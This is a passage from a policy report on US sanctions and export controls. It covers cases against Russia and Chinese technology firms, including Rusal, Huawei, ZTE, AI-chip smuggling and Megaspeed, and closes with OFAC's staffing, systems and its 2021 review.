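The Treasury removed Rusal, EN+ and a power company, EuroSibEnergo, from the list on 27 January 2019. Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stake in each company below 50%, and Rusal and EN+ had agreed to replace much of their boards and report regularly to the Treasury (Mining Weekly, *Trump lifts Rusal, EN+ sanctions as Glencore shuffles stake*). Deripaska stayed on the list. Some of his shares went to VTB (BOFIT, *United States Treasury lifts sanctions on Russian aluminium giant Rusal*, 2019), which was itself under sectoral sanctions.

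Many in Congress thought the Treasury had let Deripaska off lightly. *Rusal shares soar, aluminum falls as U.S. lifts sanctions* (Zengerle and Ivanova, 2019) describes a lobbying campaign of almost ten months before the Treasury's decision. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members voted the same way, three short of the 60 needed to proceed.

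Whether the Rusal sanctions worked depends on their purpose. They changed who controlled a major company, which few sanctions achieve. But the Treasury had listed Deripaska in response to the Russian government's conduct, including its election interference, and that conduct did not change.

The case also showed that a company's size is a poor guide to whether OFAC can safely block it. A company with 7% of a market may be easy to replace if its competitors have spare capacity and its customers can switch quickly. Rusal's customers could not switch quickly, partly because smelters need a steady supply of alumina. OFAC could have learned this before the listing by asking European manufacturers, or limited the damage by issuing longer licences on the first day. It had to make concessions in public, and other large companies could see that the harm sanctions would do to their customers might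 protect them from being listed.

### Freezing the central bank's reserves

From December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the United States and its allies warned Russia of severe new sanctions, the Congressional Research Service notes. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Four days later OFAC prohibited Americans from dealing with Russia's central bank.

A central bank's foreign reserves are mostly bonds and deposits held through institutions abroad. It can sell them to support its own currency or to pay for imports in a crisis. Russia had about $630 billion in reserves and had moved most of it out of dollars since 2014. But much of it was in euros, pounds and yen, and the countries that issued those currencies joined the freeze. The freeze immobilised around $300 billion, most of it in Europe and only a few billion in the United States. Russia could still use its gold and its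 Chinese yuan.

The rouble lost about a third of its value within two weeks. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, restricted withdrawals of foreign currency and made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings. By late April the rouble was back at its pre-war level. Export earnings helped a great deal, because the United States was still designing its sanctions to keep oil and gas flowing. OFAC licensed energy payments through VTB and other sanctioned banks, and kept renewing that licence until March 2025.

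Russia could still earn money from energy sales under the energy licence, even though the freeze had blocked its access to existing savings. This helps explain why such a large financial shock did only moderate damage. *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) describes the effect of the post-invasion sanctions as mixed, with official Russian statistics showing only a moderate contraction.

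GAO's *U.S. Agencies Should Establish Targets to Better Assess Effectiveness* (2025) estimates that Russian growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than it would have been without that year's events, which included the war as well as sanctions. GAO found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024. Heavy military spending was raising output in those years, so sanctions may still have been hurting civilians or investment.

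Trade data show a more lasting effect. Western countries banned exports to Russia of goods, including advanced chips, that had made up 36% of its pre-war imports by value. Makarin, Nigmatulina and their co-authors (2025) found that direct imports of these goods fell by 62%, but that the fall was 27% when they included goods that reached Russia through third countries.

### A cap on the price of oil

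In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia tried to reduce Russia's oil income without reducing the world's supply of oil. They let their firms ship or insure Russian crude only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. A Greek tanker with British insurance could carry a cargo that an Indian refiner had bought at $58, for instance, but not one bought at $65. Russia would still earn more by selling at $58 than by leaving the oil in the ground.

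After the $60 price cap took effect, Russian crude at first sold for far below the world price. The cap may not have been the main reason, because the EU banned most imports of Russian crude on the same day and left Russia with fewer buyers. Russia bought hundreds of old tankers and insured them outside the West so it could ignore the cap. By the second half of 2023, much of its oil was selling above the cap. OFAC began sanctioning individual tankers that October, which made the cap more expensive to evade.

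### Threatening foreign banks

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, applied to Russia the method used on Iran. It let the Treasury block foreign banks, or close their American correspondent accounts, if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to include nearly everyone it had blocked under the main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB.

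Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates responded by delaying or refusing Russian payments, even for ordinary goods. Much of the trade then moved to small regional banks and middlemen with little dollar business to lose, as Iran's trade had moved to Bank of Kunlun. In January 2025 OFAC blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions.

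### Rosneft and Lukoil

On 22 October 2025 OFAC blocked Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, and 34 of their subsidiaries (Goodwin, *Crude Awakening*, 2025). President Trump had held off on major sanctions until then, and earlier that month had said he would meet Putin (Bloomberg Law, *US Sanctions Rosneft and Lukoil in Push For Ukraine Talks*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Bessent called for "an immediate ceasefire" in a statement (Interfax-Ukraine, *U.S. Treasury Department imposes sanctions against Rosneft, Lukoil*, 2025).

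The two companies produced about half of Russia's oil, so they mattered far more to the world economy than Rusal. Yet the oil price rose only about 5% the next day. Oil was plentiful, and traders probably expected Russian crude to keep reaching China and India through intermediaries.

OFAC also had exemptions ready this time. On the day of the listing, it gave companies until 21 November to wind down their dealings and let Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia stay open until then, according to K2 Integrity. It also kept an exemption for the Caspian pipeline, which carries mostly Kazakh oil across Russia to the Black Sea. That licence had no end date, according to Steptoe's *US Targets Rosneft and Lukoil in First Russia Sanctions Action Under Trump*.

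OFAC kept renewing some of the short exemptions. On 15 October 2026, almost a year after the listing, it issued the fifth version of the petrol station licence and renewed another for Lukoil's companies in Bulgaria (OFAC's *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation; Issuance of New and Amended General Licenses* (2026)). The renewals suggest that host countries still could not easily do without Lukoil's foreign businesses. They also give OFAC some control, because it can change the terms each time or let a licence lapse.

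### Did the graduated approach deter Russia?

The case that it did rests on what Russia refrained from doing in 2014 and 2015. Western leaders threatened broad sanctions if Russia disrupted Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, and the vote went ahead largely without interference outside the areas that separatists held. Russia supported parts of a ceasefire in September 2014, soon after the debt limits tightened. Early in 2015, its forces and the separatists did not go on to take the port of Mariupol. Harrell thinks the threat of further sanctions may have contributed each time. Because the United States had started with limited measures, it could still threaten harsher ones.

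Critics reply that Russia kept Crimea, expanded the war in the Donbas and then launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite explicit warnings. The Washington Institute cites a 2007 study by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott, which found that sanctions work less well when governments increase them step by step. Gradual sanctions give the target time to adapt. Between 2014 and 2022 Russia paid off much of its foreign debt and rebuilt its reserves, so by 2022, as Keerati notes, a ban on lending could hurt fewer companies.

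An opponent can also learn from graduated steps how far it can safely go. Harrell describes a cycle in which Russia escalated to just below the level it expected to trigger new sanctions, or to a level where it thought the sanctions would be bearable, and then offered talks.

Harrell's examples are weak evidence, since Ukrainian resistance and the losses Russia would have suffered taking a city like Mariupol could explain its restraint equally well. At most, calibrated sanctions seem to have affected the timing and extent of particular Russian moves. They did not change Putin's larger aim. But the critics can't show that harsher sanctions at the start would have worked better. The EU traded much more with Russia than the United States did, and it might have refused to join an Iran-style embargo in 2014. Without its participation, Russian companies could have gone on borrowing in Europe.

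Calibration also requires a credible promise to reduce sanctions. Lew wanted measures that officials could ratchet "up or down" in response to Russia's behaviour. CAATSA made sanctions harder to ease by giving Congress a chance to block significant relief. Blanc and Weiss, in a review for the Carnegie Endowment, write that distrust of Trump led many members of Congress to favour tougher sanctions, partly to limit what he could do. Putin therefore had reason to doubt that concessions would bring relief.

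Deripaska had less reason for doubt, because the Treasury told him what to do and he could do it himself. His companies came off the list nine months after they were added. Rosneft and Lukoil do not have that control, because only the Russian government can stop the war.

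## Sanctions and export controls in technology cases, 2018 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), not the Treasury, imposed the US part of the ban on Western chip exports to Russia after 2022. BIS controls goods, software and technical knowledge rather than money. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it may regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that the Act also lets the bureau list foreign parties that threaten US security or foreign policy.

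BIS often refuses the licences needed to send American goods to a company on the Entity List. Foreign-made goods can fall under the same rules if they contain enough controlled American parts or if their maker used certain American technology. Unlike OFAC's primary sanctions, BIS's controls still apply to a product no matter how many times foreigners resell it.

### One chip buyer under each system

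Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants $10 million of networking chips, designed in California and made in Taiwan. It sets up a wholly owned shell company in Kuala Lumpur, which orders the chips from a dealer in Singapore and pays in dollars through a Malaysian bank. The table compares an Entity List entry on the strictest terms with an OFAC blocking order.

| | BIS has listed the Shenzhen company | OFAC has blocked the Shenzhen company |
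|---|---|---|
| The chips | The dealer needs a licence if it knows who will receive them, though no American is selling | OFAC's rules do not control goods that no American sells |
| The dollar payment | It can clear, unless a bank knows that it pays for an illegal shipment | The New York bank must freeze it |
| The shell company | BIS has to list it separately | Blocked automatically, because of who owns it |
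| Paying in yuan instead | Makes no difference | Takes the New York bank out of the deal and leaves only the threat of secondary sanctions |
| The Malaysian bank | Keeps its US account | Could lose its US account, if the programme includes secondary sanctions |
| The buyer's other business | It can still hold dollars, borrow and sell to Americans | Stops wherever an American or a US bank is involved |

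The dealer and the New York bank see only the name of a new Malaysian company, which is a weakness in both systems.

### Where the two systems connect

Commerce chairs the committee that decides on Entity List entries, and the Treasury takes part only where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. It can list a company for what it may do later if specific facts point to a significant risk. Since March 2024, BIS has also required licences for goods going to people whom OFAC blocks under 14 of its programmes.

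Banks also connect the sanctions and export control systems. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert, asking banks to watch for payments that might be for goods bound for Russia and to include a code phrase in any suspicious activity report so that BIS agents could find it. Warning signs included a trading company founded after the invasion and a customer who suddenly began buying electronics. In a little over a year, banks filed 333 such reports, covering nearly $1 billion. A second alert followed in May 2023, and a notice that November extended the request to evasion of export controls anywhere in the world.

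The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom also agreed on a list of "common high-priority" goods that Russia needed for its weapons. By 2024 it contained 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. The codes help customs officers and exporters more than banks, because payment messages don't normally include them. A bank sees the code only if it is financing the shipment and has the paperwork.

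BIS forbids anyone, including a bank, to finance a shipment while knowing that it violates export controls. This standard is much more lenient than OFAC's strict liability. A bank that unknowingly finances smuggled chips does not break the BIS rule, so it has less reason to check for them.

The Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to pursue criminal cases. The Treasury was not a founding member. The strike force pairs prosecutors in several American cities with BIS, FBI and Homeland Security agents, and it brought 14 cases in its first year.

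### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had used front companies to send American components to Iran. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, about $101 million of which went to OFAC. BIS suspended part of its fine and a seven-year ban on buying American goods, on condition that ZTE kept its promises, including one to discipline the employees responsible. ZTE instead paid most of them their full bonuses and lied about it.

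BIS banned American exports to ZTE on 15 April 2018, nine days after OFAC blocked Rusal. ZTE could not make its phones and network equipment without American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. BIS ended the ban in July.

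ZTE had paid OFAC's fine without much trouble, but the supply ban nearly closed the company in a month, and no bank had to freeze its assets. A ban works this fast only if the target has no other supplier, and after 2018 Chinese companies had a strong reason to find one.

### Huawei

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei controlled Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran, but told HSBC that Skycom was merely a partner. HSBC then cleared about $100 million of Skycom's payments through the United States. American prosecutors treated the false description as bank fraud because it exposed HSBC to penalties under OFAC's Iran sanctions. At their request, Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018. She went home in September 2021 after admitting that she had misled the bank.

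The Treasury's sanctions therefore gave prosecutors their case, but BIS's export controls did the commercial damage. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei at first got round the listing by having TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, make Huawei's own chip designs in Taiwan. In May and August 2020 BIS widened its "foreign direct product" rule to cover chips made abroad with American software or machines if Huawei was a party to the deal. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such machines, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

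Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand to keep that business supplied. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for having continued to sell to Huawei.

Huawei then recovered. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was within about 3% of the 2020 peak. It also seems to have found ways around the rule. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had been supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any link to Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The controls clearly reduced Huawei's sales for several years. They may also have sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, though the Chinese government was already spending heavily on that.

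### An investment ban in place of blocking

The Treasury places only light restrictions on large Chinese technology companies. In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from buying securities of companies that the Defense Department had identified as tied to China's military. Xiaomi, a phone maker, sued, and in March 2021 a federal judge suspended its designation because the evidence was thin. The Defense Department had cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award to its founder.

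President Biden rewrote the ban that June and had the Treasury choose the companies, in consultation with State and Defense. OFAC now publishes a separate list, which started with 59 names, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade these companies' public shares or bonds but may still do other business with them. The ban covers subsidiaries only if OFAC names them.

The ban can have only a limited effect. OFAC listed SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, in December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month. The ban threatens Huawei even less because its employees own its shares through a union committee, and the shares do not trade on any exchange.

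Washington has several reasons not to put such companies on the SDN list. Huawei's equipment runs phone networks in many countries, and their operators need to pay Huawei for repairs and software. A blocking order would also cover every subsidiary that Huawei owns by half or more, and Chinese banks would have to choose between doing business with a national champion and keeping their accounts in New York. China could retaliate against American companies or cut off minerals they need. OFAC disrupted the shipping market in September 2019 when it blocked a tanker subsidiary of the Chinese shipping group COSCO for carrying Iranian oil. Freight rates soared, and OFAC removed the subsidiary from its list four months later.

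Export controls also fit the purpose better than sanctions. If the aim is to keep China from getting advanced chips, it makes little sense to stop an African phone company from paying Huawei. The drawback is that a company on the Entity List keeps its income and can spend it on replacing American technology.

OFAC has been more willing to block small Chinese technology companies. In January 2025 it put Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity firm, on the SDN list over hacking. A case from October 2026 concerns AI directly. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, secretly worked with two Chinese companies while taking AI trade secrets from Google. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to ChinaTechNews'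 *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. OFAC carried out the decision under a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) puts the MiraclePlus funds on a "menu-based" list, where each entry gives its own terms, rather than on the SDN list. The terms are nearly as severe as those of an SDN listing. OFAC blocked the funds' property and prohibited all transactions with them except imports of goods, though it issued a licence for winding down existing business. Investors in a Chinese AI start-up can therefore lose access to dollars over secrets that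 its founder stole, even if they had no part in the theft.

### The BIS ownership rule

For years a company on the Entity List could keep buying through subsidiaries, because BIS treated them as separate companies. On 29 September 2025 BIS adopted a version of OFAC's 50 percent rule, which made the foreign companies it covered subject to the same licence requirements as their listed owners. An exporter that knew a listed party held a stake in a foreign company had to determine the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

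The rule would have covered the shell company in Kuala Lumpur, but it was in force for only six weeks. China responded with export controls of its own, and the two governments agreed to a truce when Trump and Xi met at the end of October. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. On 9 November, China said it would keep its controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. As of early December 2026, a listed company's subsidiary is therefore still not automatically restricted. Unlike OFAC's ownership rule, BIS's became a bargaining chip almost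 immediately, probably because it affected China most.

### Payment trails in chip-smuggling cases

The most advanced AI chips are under tighter control than the networking chips in the example. Since October 2022 BIS has required a licence to send them to anyone in China, listed or not, and it later extended this to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Smugglers therefore have to hide where the chips are going as well as who owns the buyer. Money has helped prosecutors to find out, as in three American cases from 2025:

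- **ALX Solutions, California.** The company declared shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia. According to prosecutors, those firms never paid for the goods. Payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.
- **Janford Realtor, Florida.** Four people allegedly used a property company that had never handled any property to buy chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. They sent 400 to China through other countries, and received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.
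- **Hao Global, Texas.** The company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. More than $50 million of the funding came from China by wire transfer.

In each case, the declared customer and the real payer were in different places. Neither shipping records nor payment records alone would show this, which is the best argument for having banks and export agents share data. But investigators could have started from a shipment and subpoenaed the bank records. Suspicious activity reports are confidential by law, so outsiders can't tell whether FinCEN's data started any of these cases. OFAC had no evident role in them, and the transfers were not frozen at the time, since none of the senders had to be on an OFAC list.

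### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rented Chinese customers computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials suspected it of also diverting chips to China, which it denied.

The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). Under the committee's rules, a majority of the Entity List committee can outvote Commerce. Bessent's complaint suggests that this makes little difference if the department that chairs the committee and issues the rules doesn't want to act. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have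 delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026).

OFAC could not easily have acted in Commerce's place, because its China-related programmes cover areas such as military companies, hacking and stolen secrets rather than the diversion of chips. Trump could have signed a new order under IEEPA, but that would have threatened the same truce.

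The Treasury gained influence over export rules in another way. Within days of Bessent's complaint, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It addresses a gap in controls on physical goods, under which a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy.

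The interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes. First, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that serve such companies must identify the end users, much as banks must identify whoever is behind an account. Second, advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

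On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS did not have to prove that any chip had reached China. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among those listed.

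Huang, whom Nvidia's board had just reinstated, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was a smuggler, though the Justice Department was also investigating.

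Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named intermediaries in third countries and remote access as the main concerns (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee oversees both Treasury sanctions and export controls, but it directed its pressure at Commerce, authorising a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

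### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic said it would have to switch the models off for all its customers to comply (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

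The Treasury had no announced part in this, and its usual powers would have suited the case poorly. Blocking under IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and Anthropic is an American company offering its own software. OFAC could have barred Anthropic from serving particular foreign users by listing them, but only if it knew who they were. Commerce could restrict the models without naming any users. Anthropic then faced much the same problem as a bank with an unclear sanctions list. It presumably had no quick way to establish each customer's nationality, so Americans lost access too.

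## Overuse, staffing and the 2021 Treasury review

OFAC normally has to name its targets, so the length of its lists gives a rough idea of how much it does. The lists held 912 names in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021, according to figures the Treasury released with its sanctions review that year. *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list* (Shalal, 2026) puts the total in July 2026 at more than 17,000.

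These totals are different from the number of names OFAC adds in a year, but the two are easily confused, partly because their growth rates are similar. The total grew by 933% between 2000 and 2021. The US Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027 says the yearly number of new sanctions has risen by more than 1,000% since September 2001.

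| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the lists at one time | 912 (2000) | 9,421 (2021); over 17,000 (July 2026) |
| New names in a year | 880 (2017) | Over 3,000 (2024) |
| Laws and orders OFAC can use to list someone | 69 (2000) | 176 (2021) |

The total rises whenever OFAC adds more names than it removes, even in a slow year. By October 2021 OFAC had made over 12,000 designations and nearly 3,000 removals, according to the U.S. Treasury, so it had reversed about one designation in four. The total grew by roughly 12% a year up to 2021 and 13% a year afterwards. In percentage terms the growth has hardly sped up, but 13% of a long list is a lot of names. OFAC's lists grew by about 400 names a year before 2021 and by about 1,600 a year since. (The 2026 total may include some of OFAC's smaller lists, which would exaggerate the recent growth a little.)

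OFAC added most of the new names under powers it already had. Presidents and Congress created or changed eight sanctions programmes in fiscal 2021 and 11 in fiscal 2022, but only two in fiscal 2023, three in fiscal 2024 and four in fiscal 2025. OFAC still added 3,000 names in 2024.

### Money without enough people

GAO reported in 2020 that OFAC's budget had grown by 58% after inflation, from $29.7 million in fiscal 2014 to $46.8 million in fiscal 2019. OFAC had trouble using the money to hire staff. Between the start of fiscal 2014 and the start of fiscal 2020, its authorised posts rose by half, from 173 to 259, but the number filled rose by only a quarter, from 163 to 204.

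| Post, at the start of fiscal 2020 | Authorised | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions investigators, who build cases against targets | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| Licensing officers | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Compliance officers | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Enforcement officers | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Policy analysts | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| All OFAC posts | 259 | 55 | 21% |

OFAC's worst staff shortages were in licensing and compliance. Nine of the 25 licensing officer posts were vacant, so each of the remaining 16 officers had over 50% more applications than they would have had in a fully staffed office. OFAC had also assigned most of its new posts to the Office of Global Targeting, which finds names to add to the sanctions list, so the expansion did little for importers waiting for licences or charities unsure whether they needed one.

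Officials gave GAO three reasons for the vacancies. Investigators need top-secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence, and in February 2019 the government had a backlog of about 565,000 background investigations of all kinds. OFAC also lacked the "direct-hire" authority that let other agencies, including intelligence agencies, skip the usual competitive ranking of applicants. Finally, private employers paid more. OFAC's fines probably widen that pay gap, because a bank that fears a penalty will pay well for former OFAC staff.

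The Treasury was slow to respond. It told GAO in August 2019 that it was not seeking direct-hire authority from the government's personnel office, but had changed its mind by December. OFAC began a workforce plan in fiscal 2019, but the manager in charge of it left that October, which delayed the first recommendations by three months. Congress gave TFI a special hiring authority in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020.

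The State Department was in a worse position. Its main sanctions office had 21 authorised posts at the start of fiscal 2020 and had filled fewer than half of them, after losing more than a third of its staff in a year. In late 2017 the department had closed a separate sanctions coordinator's office, whose duties included studying the effects of sanctions. In December 2020 Congress told the department to bring that office back.

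None of this establishes how many people OFAC needs. GAO found that the obvious measures of workload are poor ones. A sanctions target in a large economy like Russia's takes far more work than one in a small, isolated country, and some licences are routine while others take months.

### Growth since 2021

TFI, which contains OFAC, expanded quickly after the review. Its staff rose from 559 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2021 to 708 in fiscal 2025, and its congressional appropriation rose 30%, from $175.0 million to $227.8 million. Prices rose by about a fifth over the same period, so the real increase in funding was under 10%. These figures leave out staff paid from emergency funds for Ukraine. They also cover all of TFI, so they cannot show whether OFAC has filled its empty posts.

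The number of people who left TFI in 2025 is unclear. That year the Trump administration offered most federal employees the chance to resign but stay on the payroll, in many cases until 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. Anyone at TFI who accepted would probably still count towards the 708. The Treasury expected to spend slightly less on permanent employees' pay in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, despite a 1% raise and an almost identical staffing plan. That could mean experienced people had left, but the evidence is weak because the 2025 figure includes money carried over from earlier years.

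Staff growth has nearly stopped. TFI has requested $252.9 million for fiscal 2027, 6.4% more than the year before, and 715 full-time equivalents, only six more. Four of the six would work on intelligence computer systems and two on security checks for new employees. The two security posts address one cause of OFAC's vacancies. The request includes no more investigators or licensing officers for OFAC.

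In fiscal 2025, 46 of TFI's 708 full-time equivalents depended on reimbursements from outside its appropriation, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the request.

### OASIS and STARS

OFAC tracks its cases in a computer system called OASIS. The Treasury told Congress that OASIS is near the end of its life and "can no longer keep pace with national security demands". OFAC spends most of its technology budget on maintaining old systems and on fixed services, which leaves little for replacing those systems. The old systems also need specialised support to keep running, and requests for changes pile up.

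In April 2025 OFAC began building a replacement, STARS. It is a "low-code" platform, meaning that developers assemble much of it from ready-made parts. OFAC wants STARS to handle both classified and unclassified cases, connect to data-analysis tools, automate some steps with AI and show managers how long cases take. The Treasury has requested $3.7 million a year for it and expects the full system to take three years.

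The Treasury's inspector general had already raised the problem in April 2018, in an audit entitled *OFAC's Licensing Program Would Benefit From System Enhancements*. OFAC started on STARS seven years later. In the meantime it imposed most of its sanctions on Russia, the largest economy it has targeted on that scale.

A better system could shorten some delays by routing applications to the right official, filling in details that OFAC already holds and warning managers about cases that nobody has touched for months. OFAC would still have to wait for State Department officials to judge whether a licence suits American policy, and for investigators to get security clearances.

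### Waiting for licences and removals

OFAC has become quicker to report on its licensing work. By law it must report every quarter on applications to export food, medicine and medical devices to certain countries, including how long it took to process them. Its reports for January to September 2018 did not come out until November 2019, and its report on the two years ending in September 2016 came out in August 2019. By contrast, OFAC published its report for April to June 2026 in September 2026, according to *OFAC Consolidates Sanctions Penalties Rules, Amends Syria Terrorism List Regulations*.

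Treasury can publish these reports promptly and still be slow to issue licences. The reports also now cover only exports of such goods to Iran, so they don't show how long a Turkish importer waits to recover a frozen payment. An average waiting time for all licences would not help much either, as GAO pointed out, because it would mix easy cases with hard ones. The share of applications still undecided after six months would be more useful.

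On 29 June 2026 OFAC opened an online portal where people can petition for removal from its lists and request some of the information behind their listing. Some petitioners have waited up to two years. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* explains that the portal asks for the basic facts an official needs and shows petitioners how to organise their evidence. That should reduce incomplete petitions. The portal will also make petitions easier to file, so the queue could grow unless OFAC assigns more people to read them.

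### The five recommendations

The Treasury published its review in October 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most of the recent growth in sanctions. Officials consulted members of Congress, other agencies, businesses, charities, foreign governments, academics and the Treasury's own sanctions staff. They made five recommendations for the system as a whole but did not assess individual sanctions programmes. The recommendations have had mixed results.

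**Tie each sanction to a clear objective.** The review told Treasury officials to ask five questions before recommending a sanction:

1. Does it support a clear objective within a wider strategy?
2. Have analysts judged it to be the right tool?
3. What will it do to the target, the US economy, allies and others, and how can officials limit the unintended harm?
4. How will allies take part?
5. Will people understand it, can officials enforce it, and can they reverse it?

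These are sensible questions, and the third might have spared the Treasury its retreat over Rusal in 2018.

The review also proposed that the Treasury regularly assess whether its programmes work. The Treasury has since hired a chief sanctions economist, but in 2025 GAO was still urging agencies to set targets for the Russia sanctions so that they could tell whether the sanctions were working. TFI's published performance measures mostly count activity, such as outreach events, meetings and intelligence reports, and none tracks whether those designated changed their behaviour. One tracks whether OFAC releases its designations on time and without errors, which it did 99% of the time in fiscal 2025.

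The Treasury followed the review's advice to work with allies most closely in 2022, when it joined them in freezing Russia's reserves. The Iran campaign of 2026 also began with an appeal to allies. At a conference in Paris on 19 May, Treasury Secretary Bessent called on them to disrupt Iran's financing more forcefully, according to *Bessent urges more disruption to Iran's financing, will review US sanctions list* (Lawder, 2026). By August he was giving governments deadlines under threat of sanctions. Such threats may produce cooperation, but the review's advice was to share intelligence and agree on policy.

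To limit unintended harm, the review called for broader humanitarian exceptions and clear guidance from the day a sanction begins. OFAC's general licences of December 2022 greatly broadened the exceptions, although banks still refuse many payments that the licences allow. OFAC moved the other way in September 2026, when it suspended the Iranian remittance licence.

The 2021 review recommended making sanctions easy to understand and adapt. OFAC did this badly at first. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, it published none of the regulatory documents that TFI tracks within four months of the order or law behind them. Companies had to work from the order itself and guidance on OFAC's website. In each of the next two years, OFAC published 75% of these documents on time, matching its target. It also increased its outreach events from 26 in 2021 to 87 in 2023, before settling at 60 a year. The single set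 of penalty rules it issued in September 2026 should also help.

The review recommended investing in people and technology. TFI hired more people, but OFAC started on STARS only three and a half years after the review, and the full system is scheduled for 2028.

### The 2026 list review

Bessent announced in the same Paris speech that the Treasury would remove outdated names from its lists. OFAC removed 76 entries on 28 May and another 84 on 27 July.

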